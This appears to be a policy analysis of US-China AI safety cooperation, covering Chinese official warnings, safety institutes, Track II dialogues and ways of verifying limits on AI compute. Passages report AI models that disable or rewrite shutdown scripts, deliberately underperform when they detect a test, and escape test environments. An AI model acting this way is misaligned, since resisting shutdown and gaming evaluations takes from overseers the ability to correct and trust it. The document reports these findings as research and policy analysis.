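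Fear of catastrophe and the desire for political control can also have the same source. Sheehan and Singer describe one of the party's worries as AI escaping human control, and therefore the party's. Thorbecke (2026) similarly argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that officials who dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering still have little reason to let autonomous machines weaken the party's grip on power. This motive would support an agreement on AI risk almost as well as concern for humanity would, but it gives Beijing more reason to control systems in China than to limit what it builds.

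### How the official warnings changed

TC260's warnings have become much more specific. In version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, the committee warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data. It recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also warned about models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Its remedy was stronger assessment of flaws, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

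In version 3.0, the committee says AI is already showing signs of improving itself, and that people must watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed their control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It also calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks, in the same paragraph where it makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

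These details are modest evidence of concern. An indifferent government could have published a general warning, but it would have had less reason to have experts catalogue how models deceive their testers. Still, the guidance commits Beijing to little, because nobody has to obey it. The law scholar Wen Yuheng gave it slightly more weight. In an interview in 华侨网's Chinese-language news report *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he said that regulators could use the framework as a yardstick for companies, although it was not mandatory.

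In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to a summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This less flattering report may be more revealing, since researchers trying to impress foreigners would hardly have chosen that ranking. The ranking matches the lack of urgency that Jake Sullivan remembered.

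The Politburo session of April 2025 fits this too. Xi spoke mostly about making China self-reliant in chips and software, but he also called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 repeated that list in version 3.0, so his words reached the officials who write standards. Records of the leadership's private meetings would be more informative than a published speech, but outsiders can't read them.

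### An institute without much power

CnAISDA is China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. Its founders launched it in February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris. This gave Americans a Chinese institute to talk to, but the US government was losing interest in AI safety. At the summit, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", which Siddiqui and colleagues quote as a sign of the change in American policy.

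In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the institute's creation a pivotal moment but warned of substantial domestic obstacles. Four months later, in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), they were still asking whether its ambition would lead to influence. As the first title suggests, prominent experts built the institute themselves. This is good evidence of the experts' concern but weaker evidence of concern by the government, which gave the institute no power to regulate.

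CnAISDA's work within China is better evidence of the government's concern about AI safety than its creation, since the government could have created it only to gain a place in the international network of safety institutes. In July 2025, CnAISDA ran the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about weapons misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference.

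The frontier risk framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published that month was more practical. It set "yellow lines", at which a model's abilities call for stronger precautions, and "red lines", which developers should not cross. Shanghai AI Lab is affiliated with the state, so someone in government at least tolerated the project. But the lab could not make DeepSeek or Alibaba adopt the lines, and its own models were not the most likely to cross them.

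### Safety research and published tests

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous half-year. Concordia's later counts, reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), were about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. This nearly fourfold rise in about two years is substantial, even though monthly counts vary and AI research of every kind grew over the period. Most of the research groups are at universities, and nobody has good figures on how much money reaches independent researchers.

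Companies have done less in public. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

| Safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
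| Published test result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are also among the 31 in the first. Some companies may have tested privately, and the total includes releases from years when models could do little harm. Even so, the figures suggest that the December 2024 commitments demanded little of the companies. Scott Singer saw "a surprising consensus" in such promises between leading developers in the two countries (quoted in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety*, 2025), but the companies did not routinely publish test results. A state-affiliated institute that tested Chinese models in 2025 found high risks but did not name most of the models (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

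Chinese AI companies began to change their safety practices in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that included outside tests for severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing the weights in stages. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its flagship closed.

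Moonshot's and Zhipu's decisions are better evidence of concern than the 2024 promises, because a company that weakens its own product or lets rivals release their weights first may lose customers. Alibaba's decision to keep a model closed is harder to interpret, because a company can also do that to charge for the model.

DeepSeek went furthest in letting outsiders test its model. It paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no power to revise or veto the findings, some of which were embarrassing. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 per cent of relevant cases when testers removed the outer guardrails, and in 12 per cent when the guardrails were in place. It often recognised that it was being tested, so neither figure reliably shows how it behaves in ordinary use. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the leading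 models in all five areas tested.

Publishing the assessment was more than symbolic, although European rules on "systemic risk" give even an unconcerned company a commercial reason to commission such a test. Concordia AI ran the tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as on Chinese models, so a Chinese organisation was already comparing the two countries' systems without any agreement between their governments.

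### Optimists and sceptics

Sheehan is the best-known Western proponent of the optimistic reading. In 2024 he wrote of "mounting evidence" that China shared the concern about extreme risks. He argued that academics have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States, where executives dominate the debate, and that several of the most eminent Chinese academics were worried. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, had been raising AI safety in public since about 2020. Wen Gao, who warned in a 2021 paper on AGI that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would by default be catastrophic, had once lectured the Politburo on AI. Sheehan also pointed to the clearer official statements that followed.

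He concluded that binding agreements on advanced AI were "a long shot", noting that Chinese policy advisers often repeat the party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. He thought narrow technical cooperation was more likely. By July 2026 he was recommending "AI safety in parallel", which *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) presents as modest and pragmatic.

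Much of the optimists' evidence comes from Concordia AI, which exists to promote AI safety in China. It counts the papers, tests the models and helped write the frontier framework. These roles don't make its data wrong, and it also publishes discouraging results. In May 2026, a headline in its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

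The classic sceptical text is *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous writer in China. It was a response to Westerners who took new Chinese AI guidelines as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty. Lao Mein called the guidelines a "PR statement" and argued that even strict enforcement would prove little, because a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without offering to give up nuclear weapons. Lao Mein added that Chinese scientists knew what wording appealed to Western journals, and would not tell a friend in the Politburo to accept limits while America was crippling China's AI industry.

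Commenters complained that the post cited almost no evidence. One thought domestic nuclear regulation was at least some evidence. Another, who had done business in China, said many senior leaders were engineers who took technical arguments about safety seriously.

Lao Mein was right to distinguish regulating AI from being willing to sign a treaty, and nothing since has shown that Beijing would accept a verified limit. Lao Mein also found only one group of Chinese researchers doing technical work on alignment, and expected that on its current path the field would still not exist in five years, but three years later it was producing dozens of papers a month.

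Lao Mein's claim that China harshly punishes strange ideas also partly undermines the claim about insincerity. If the penalties are that harsh, a scientist who warns of human extinction is taking a risk, and an unconcerned one would probably keep quiet. MIRI notes that Zeng Yi, the Beijing dean who later joined Bernie Sanders's panel, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Signing was fairly risky for him, so it suggests that he is concerned, but it doesn't show that the Chinese state is.

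Later sceptics have had more evidence. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, argues that the party's political goals constrain what companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found strong optimism about AI among policymakers and the public. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and objects to the release of those systems with open weights.

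China's policy on open-weight models would be a good test of its concern about AI risk. A developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, but restricting open models would hurt Chinese companies, which have used them to win users around the world. Beijing has generally supported open release. When it introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, Concordia AI judged that the controls would not end open release.

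Chinese officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. If it requires companies to test for catastrophic risks and lets regulators block a release, it will be the first measure to pass the costly-signal test as clearly as the content rules did. A law limited to labelling AI-generated content and protecting minors would support the sceptics' view.

### When the signals came

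In September 2021, expert advisers to China's science ministry wrote that AI should always remain under human control, the first hint of official concern about losing control. There was little other visible sign of that concern when Biden approved the chip controls in early 2022. Beijing's two AI regulations from that period dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Geneva talks in May 2024 still came two months before the Third Plenum decision and four months before Framework 1.0.

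This timing weakens the critics' case about the past. Before 2023, the Chinese government showed little sign of being ready to bargain over catastrophic risk, whatever influence security-oriented researchers had on American policy. The critics can answer that American policy helped keep it unready. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing has moved back and forth between control and growth as its view of its technological and economic position changed. If leaders loosen rules when they feel behind, chip controls and talk of an American victory could have delayed Chinese regulation.

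Any such delay was limited, because Chinese concern grew fastest between 2023 and 2026, when race language was widespread in Washington. New AI capabilities seem to have influenced that concern more than race language did. Sheehan dates the first surge of discussion to the release of ChatGPT, and ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* links AI safety's return to the two governments' agenda in May 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model. TC260's Framework 3.0 also describes recent escapes from test environments.

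The same timing now helps the critics. In 2022, an American official who ruled out technical cooperation with China appeared to be giving up little. By late 2026, China had a safety institute, a growing research field and at least two leading companies that had let outsiders test their models for severe risks, so the United States would lose more by refusing to work with it.

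## What unofficial dialogues show about possible agreements

American and Chinese experts had been discussing the dangers of AI in private for more than five years when China launched its AI safety institute in February 2025. These Track II dialogues are relevant to the critics' fourth premise, that an agreement was available. If informed people from both countries could not agree even without instructions from their governments, race framing probably had little to prevent. If they could, something kept officials from acting on what the experts agreed, and race framing is only one possible cause.

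### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began the best documented of these dialogues in October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped launch it, said at an event transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that arms-race rhetoric was already circulating in both capitals. He feared that the two governments would misread each other if they built up military AI without talking. Race framing was therefore one of the reasons these experts started meeting.

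The teams had met 11 times by January 2025. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, counted 14 rounds by June 2026. The teams met roughly every six months both before and after Trump returned to office, so race language in Washington did not make the meetings less frequent.

The participants published nothing for the first few years. Early on, each team wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole thought the memos were especially useful, because a government that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers expects that rival to rush, and so has a reason to cut corners itself. The memos gave each team direct evidence that the other understood the problem.

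Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote war games for the group. In them, an AI system caused an accident, but she did not say which country owned it. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop a conventional war from escalating by mistake. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that nobody wanted to lose control of events and that almost everyone stressed keeping humans in charge.

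Agreeing on definitions was harder. In February 2024 the teams discussed their first six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems", and set the two governments' definitions side by side instead of writing a common one. They published a glossary that August, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted more than a year later that the two sides still had no agreed version. The American terms did not include "meaningful human control", which the Chinese had begun to define. This is discouraging for a verified limit on development, which would depend on exact definitions.

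According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the experts had agreed by April 2024 that weapons that use AI should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams differed more over AGI. Lu did not believe that current methods would lead to it, while Xiao Qian said Chinese scientists were fiercely divided. An agreement about existing weapons was probably easier to reach than one about a technology that some negotiators did not expect.

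### Scientists and companies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have been more ambitious. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started them with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings.

| Meeting | Main subject of the statement |
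|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI risk |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency planning, safety guarantees and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems that deceive people or pursue the wrong goals |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

In Beijing, 24 people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

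- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories also proposed ways to enforce these lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show that their systems were safe. A country would need to pass an international audit of its regulations to keep access to global markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting, added an international body that could eventually check each country's enforcement.

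Eminent scientists from both countries were therefore able to endorse something close to the most demanding level of agreement, binding restrictions with outside checks. But in the Beijing statement they named no threshold and did not decide who would conduct the audits, the kinds of details governments would probably fight over hardest.

The London statement was narrower. The scientists warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and asked governments to coordinate against this common threat. The US and Chinese governments may find that easier to accept, since neither would have to limit its own progress much. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, named the same two dangers, hacking and biological weapons, as shared concerns.

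OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere also held unofficial talks with Chinese experts, meeting in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and the Financial Times revealed them in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reported that the governments knew about the talks. Anthropic took part a year before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his plan for democracies to stay ahead of China, so a company could promote the race and still talk to the other side. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Their absence limited what the talks could achieve on shared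 testing, which needs the companies that build the models.

### What the two countries could share

Siddiqui and colleagues found that official American and Chinese descriptions of AI risks mostly overlapped, but that there was less agreement about remedies. They sorted 430 passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. The overlap was strong on only two approaches: bringing interested groups together and using AI to improve safety. It was moderate on outside audits, registration and model testing, and weak on legal liability and disclosure.

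Even where the two countries' approaches overlap moderately, they can still differ greatly. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed that information as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know how much a model would add to a weapon-maker's abilities. The two countries would have to agree on what a joint test was measuring before they ran it.

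The study has two weaknesses. The researchers settled disagreements about how to classify passages by discussion and did not report how often they disagreed. They also relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked before they published, so part of the American position they described was already out of date.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which safety research two rivals could do together without giving much away. It assesses four areas against four dangers: making AI more powerful everywhere, helping the rival catch up, exposing secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do harm. The table gives an example and a leading danger for each area.

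| Area | Example | A leading danger | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | A rival could plant a flaw that lets it cheat | Lower |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government could shape the rules to favour its own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A rival could use it to build harmful systems | Higher |
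| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Testers could reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | Higher |

Experts would risk little by sharing a method for testing whether a model gives biased answers, but a test of its ability to attack power stations might reveal how the stations are protected. Such selective sharing has a nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation, which were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

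These are reasoned judgements, not experimental results. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so the paper is better evidence of what Western experts would share than of what the Chinese government would accept. It still gives the critics some support on shared testing practice, because American officials excluded work that these experts consider fairly safe when they ruled out technical collaboration before the 2024 Geneva talks.

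RAND and CSET, the institutions that critics most often blame for the race story, both contributed to research on cooperating with China. Two of the paper's authors worked at RAND, and Siddiqui and colleagues adapted a classification system from CSET.

American and Chinese university scientists worked together on AI safety without an official agreement. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China became the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and has remained so. Most American safety papers, however, had no foreign co-author. The data also stop before 2023, so they do not cover the period after the idea of a race to AGI had spread in Washington.

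### From experts to officials

Unofficial work most plausibly reached officials on the issue of nuclear command. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams announced their agreement on human control seven months before Biden and Xi accepted the same principle in Lima. In between, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) judged that excluding AI from nuclear command had never appealed to Beijing as a negotiating point. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who led the American team, later said with pride that the presidents had endorsed the principle.

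The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the commitment, but does not prove it. Washington already wanted such a commitment, so the dialogue would mainly have influenced Beijing. No Chinese official appears to have credited it publicly, and the long official negotiations before Lima may have mattered more. The dialogue may still have helped, because Chinese officials who distrusted the American proposal could consult Tsinghua experts who had discussed the idea with Americans for years.

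In May 2024 Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, attended a Track II meeting in Thailand, separate from the Brookings and Tsinghua talks. He told DefenseScoop (2024) that unofficial talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear command should help to inform government work.

The official Geneva talks that month went badly despite any such help. Ryan Hass of Brookings has called them "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. By then his own dialogue had spent more than four years clarifying how each side understood the subject, but officials evidently did not use that work.

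Supporters of Track II talks often cite the Pugwash conferences, Cold War meetings of scientists from both blocs. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties, including the partial nuclear test ban. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting and has funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so it has a stake in the comparison. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference in 1957, which suggests that IDAIS could still prove influential.

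### How much the experts' agreement is worth

People who attend unofficial dialogues have chosen to spend time on AI risk, so they will agree more readily than officials who must also worry about trade, Taiwan and the next election. Xiao said the Brookings–Tsinghua teams persisted partly because both thought the subject extremely important.

The Chinese participants are not independent of the state. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the signatories of the Beijing red lines included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the meeting. These ties make it hard to distinguish the signatories' private beliefs from opinions Beijing permits. But they also give the signatures some diplomatic value, because a former vice foreign minister would probably not endorse international audits if Chinese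 leaders found the idea unacceptable.

The US government put the academy on the Entity List a year after the academy hosted the red-lines meeting. Chinese scientists could reasonably conclude that helping to organise safety talks would not protect them from American restrictions.

Agreeing also commits the participants to little. Edelman sees governments' "total deniability" as an advantage because it lets experts explore ideas safely. But a participant's signature reveals little about what their government would give up. Chinese and American professors can support registering large training runs without having to order Alibaba to stop one or win over the Senate.

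Chinese participants are much more modest when they discuss what the two governments could do now. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua writes that distrust and the difficulty of verification still constrain cooperation on military AI. He advises building on agreed principles before moving to substantive military talks, and thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, proposes exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents, and warns that sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic.

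The dialogues therefore support the fourth premise quite well for joint statements, regular talks and an incident channel, and somewhat for shared testing practice. For a verified limit, they show only that some respected scientists in both countries wanted one.

### Testimony about safety advocates in China

Participants are also the main source for the claim that American race rhetoric weakened people in China who argue for safety. The most direct testimony is a remark Samm Sacks reported from Shanghai that the White House's 2025 AI plan had made such advocacy very hard. Someone very likely said this, but Transformer published the remark about nine months later without naming the speaker, so readers cannot tell whether that person advised ministers or had only followed the news. The evidence would be much stronger if a named adviser described a specific proposal that stalled after the plan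 came out.

Xiao is a named source with years of experience. In January 2025 she said that tension between the two countries had limited the dialogue's progress and that new sanctions made talks more difficult. This is first-hand evidence that American actions did harm. In *Beyond the AI Race* she also blames the rhetoric, arguing that it makes cooperation hard to pursue "without appearing to concede advantage". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI similarly told Transformer that race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Both women work on cooperation and want more of it, so they know the subject but also have a reason to stress the obstacles. Neither gives an example of a Chinese official who turned against safety because of what Americans said.

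However, hostile language did not prevent a sympathetic hearing in China for one argument about AI safety, at least among people who follow technology news. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on AI risk that also harshly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that the next day AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese platform WeChat, summarised the essay faithfully and called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

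Chinese leaders' interest in AI safety may have depended more on China's technical progress than on talk of a race. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that officials treated the safety of advanced models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and paid more attention as those models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, chip controls that kept China behind may have hurt safety advocates there more than talk of a race did.

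## Whether agreements failed because they could not be verified

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted governments to register large training runs and audit one another's rules, but they did not settle how to catch a country that lied. That gap supports an alternative to the critics' explanation. If neither government could tell whether the other was cheating, both had reason to refuse any serious limit on AI, and would have refused even if nobody had called AI a race. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for a government only if it is confident that its rival is under restraint too.

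Arms control offers some support for this view. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades working out how to verify it. New ways of checking missiles also helped make possible the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banning intermediate-range missiles.

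### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Inspectors can count missiles, but a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy onto portable drives. If a country promised to delete a dangerous model and inspectors watched it do so, the inspectors still could not tell whether a copy survived elsewhere.

Models and chips also have many uses. A data centre that serves hospitals can also be used to plan cyberattacks, so finding it does not show whether its owner is breaking a rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that testing a country's public AI products would miss the systems it kept private.

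A closer inspection would reveal more, including secrets. An inspector who could read a model's code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could steal them. Bucknall and colleagues note that even an inspector who only counted machines might learn about their weaknesses. Compliance is also harder to prove than cheating, because one illegal training run is enough to prove a violation, while a government that has complied must account for every large group of chips in the country to prove it.

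Most proposals focus on chips because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

### Ways of checking

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods by how close they were to use. The table groups the most important ones and adds Baker and colleagues' judgement of whistleblower programmes.

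| Method | Readiness | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near: needs engineering but no new science | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Data-centre monitoring | Ready for finding large sites; near for telling AI from other work | Small or disguised sites |
| Records of training runs | Needs research | Runs that nobody declares |
| On-chip mechanisms | Needs research | Tampering by the owner, or a backdoor from the maker |
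| Inspections | Ready | Sites the inspectors don't know about |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Staff who are loyal or afraid |

A chip registry would resemble the accounts nuclear inspectors keep of uranium. The factory would give each chip an identity number, and the chip's owners would report every sale and move until they scrapped it. To confirm a chip's location, a trusted server could send it a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to fake answers. Video tours are another cheap substitute for a visit, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points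 out that an owner could fake them with AI.

Satellite images and electricity records help monitors find data centres, but learning what the chips inside are doing is harder. Where operators cooperated, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari found no systematic test against an operator who was trying to disguise the work.

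Baker and colleagues propose attaching devices to the chips to intercept the data passing between them or measure their power use. Harack and colleagues think engineers might produce such devices in as little as several months of focused work. The devices would not need the most advanced factories, so the two governments could make them together. The governments could also check finished devices without damaging them. Baker and colleagues, however, expect that cheats will be able to get around the devices until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

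Records of training runs would let inspectors check a developer's claims. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy. The inspectors later choose a few intervals, and a computer that both sides trust repeats those parts of the training. If the results match the fingerprints, the record is probably accurate. The inspectors then add up the computing time in the records that pass this check and compare it with the total the data centre could have supplied. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a computer that both sides trust "a tall order", since neither government would want its models on a machine that the other might have altered.

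With on-chip mechanisms, a chip would count its own operations. In some designs it would also stop working unless an authority renewed its licence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are debugging tools that an owner could probably manipulate. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and four more years to get them into wide use.

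Inspections could begin at once. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Governments can also limit what inspectors see. Bucknall and colleagues note that under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

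Whistleblower programmes rely on a large secret project needing many people, some of whom may be frightened of what they are building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises the possibility of paying people who report violations, but acknowledges that this could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

Baker and colleagues put most of their hope in combining verification methods. If three independent methods each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But a secret data centre of unregistered chips could defeat several methods at once, because inspectors would not visit it and nobody would declare its training runs. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the weakest point in any agreement.

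### A training run of 10^26 operations

If the two governments banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the level above which Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report to the government, a developer would need about 32,000 chips roughly as fast as an H100 to reach the limit in 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and this estimate assumes it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it would perform 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, which is roughly 1/32,000 of the limit.

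A data centre of that size is easy to detect if nobody is hiding it. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, it would draw about 32 megawatts continuously and need cooling towers or unusually large chillers. The one study they rely on tested a program that examined satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips, but missed all of the few smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

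Even a large site might go undetected if it were deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. According to data they cite, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have been traced to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for about 30 training runs of this size at once.

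Whether a limit on computation can be verified also depends on how low it is. Suppose inspectors confirmed that records were accurate for 95 per cent of the computing time at a declared site with 32,000 chips. The other 5 per cent could have supplied 5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is far below a limit of 10^26, but five times the strictest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

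A developer could also hide more easily by training more slowly. Spreading the same run over ten months would take about 9,500 chips, few enough to bring the site under 10 megawatts. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed, without the delay. If, for illustration, they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a developer could match today's 32,000-chip run with about 11,000 chips after one year and 1,200 after three. To keep covering equally dangerous models, governments would have to lower the limit until it included sites that satellites cannot identify.

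Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, weakens any rule that applies only to large sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that distributing a run of 10^26 operations is very expensive, and that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections together could restore oversight. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses capping the memory of unmonitored sites or monitoring smaller sites, though monitoring smaller sites would make inspections more intrusive.

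A limit on training also misses some of what makes a model dangerous. Developers can improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computation when people use it (inference). They can also train it further for a particular purpose (fine-tuning). Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation, which in this example is at most about 320 chips for 90 days.

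*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long an agreement could last as verification gets harder. Two countries pause AI development, but their computing power keeps growing. Each month, a country that cheated would need less time to reach the frontier where both had stopped, and inspectors would have less time to respond. The pause can last as long as the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the pause can last about 19 months, or longer if monitoring is cheaper. The figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but the model suggests that imperfect checks might support a short pause even if they could not support a permanent one.

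### Agreements that need little or no checking

Difficulty with verification can explain why governments failed to reach an agreement only if they would have needed to check each other's compliance. In 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed which kinds of agreement countries could verify.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
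| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They left out pure declarations of intent, which nobody can verify. Governments still make such declarations and sometimes accept binding treaties without checks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

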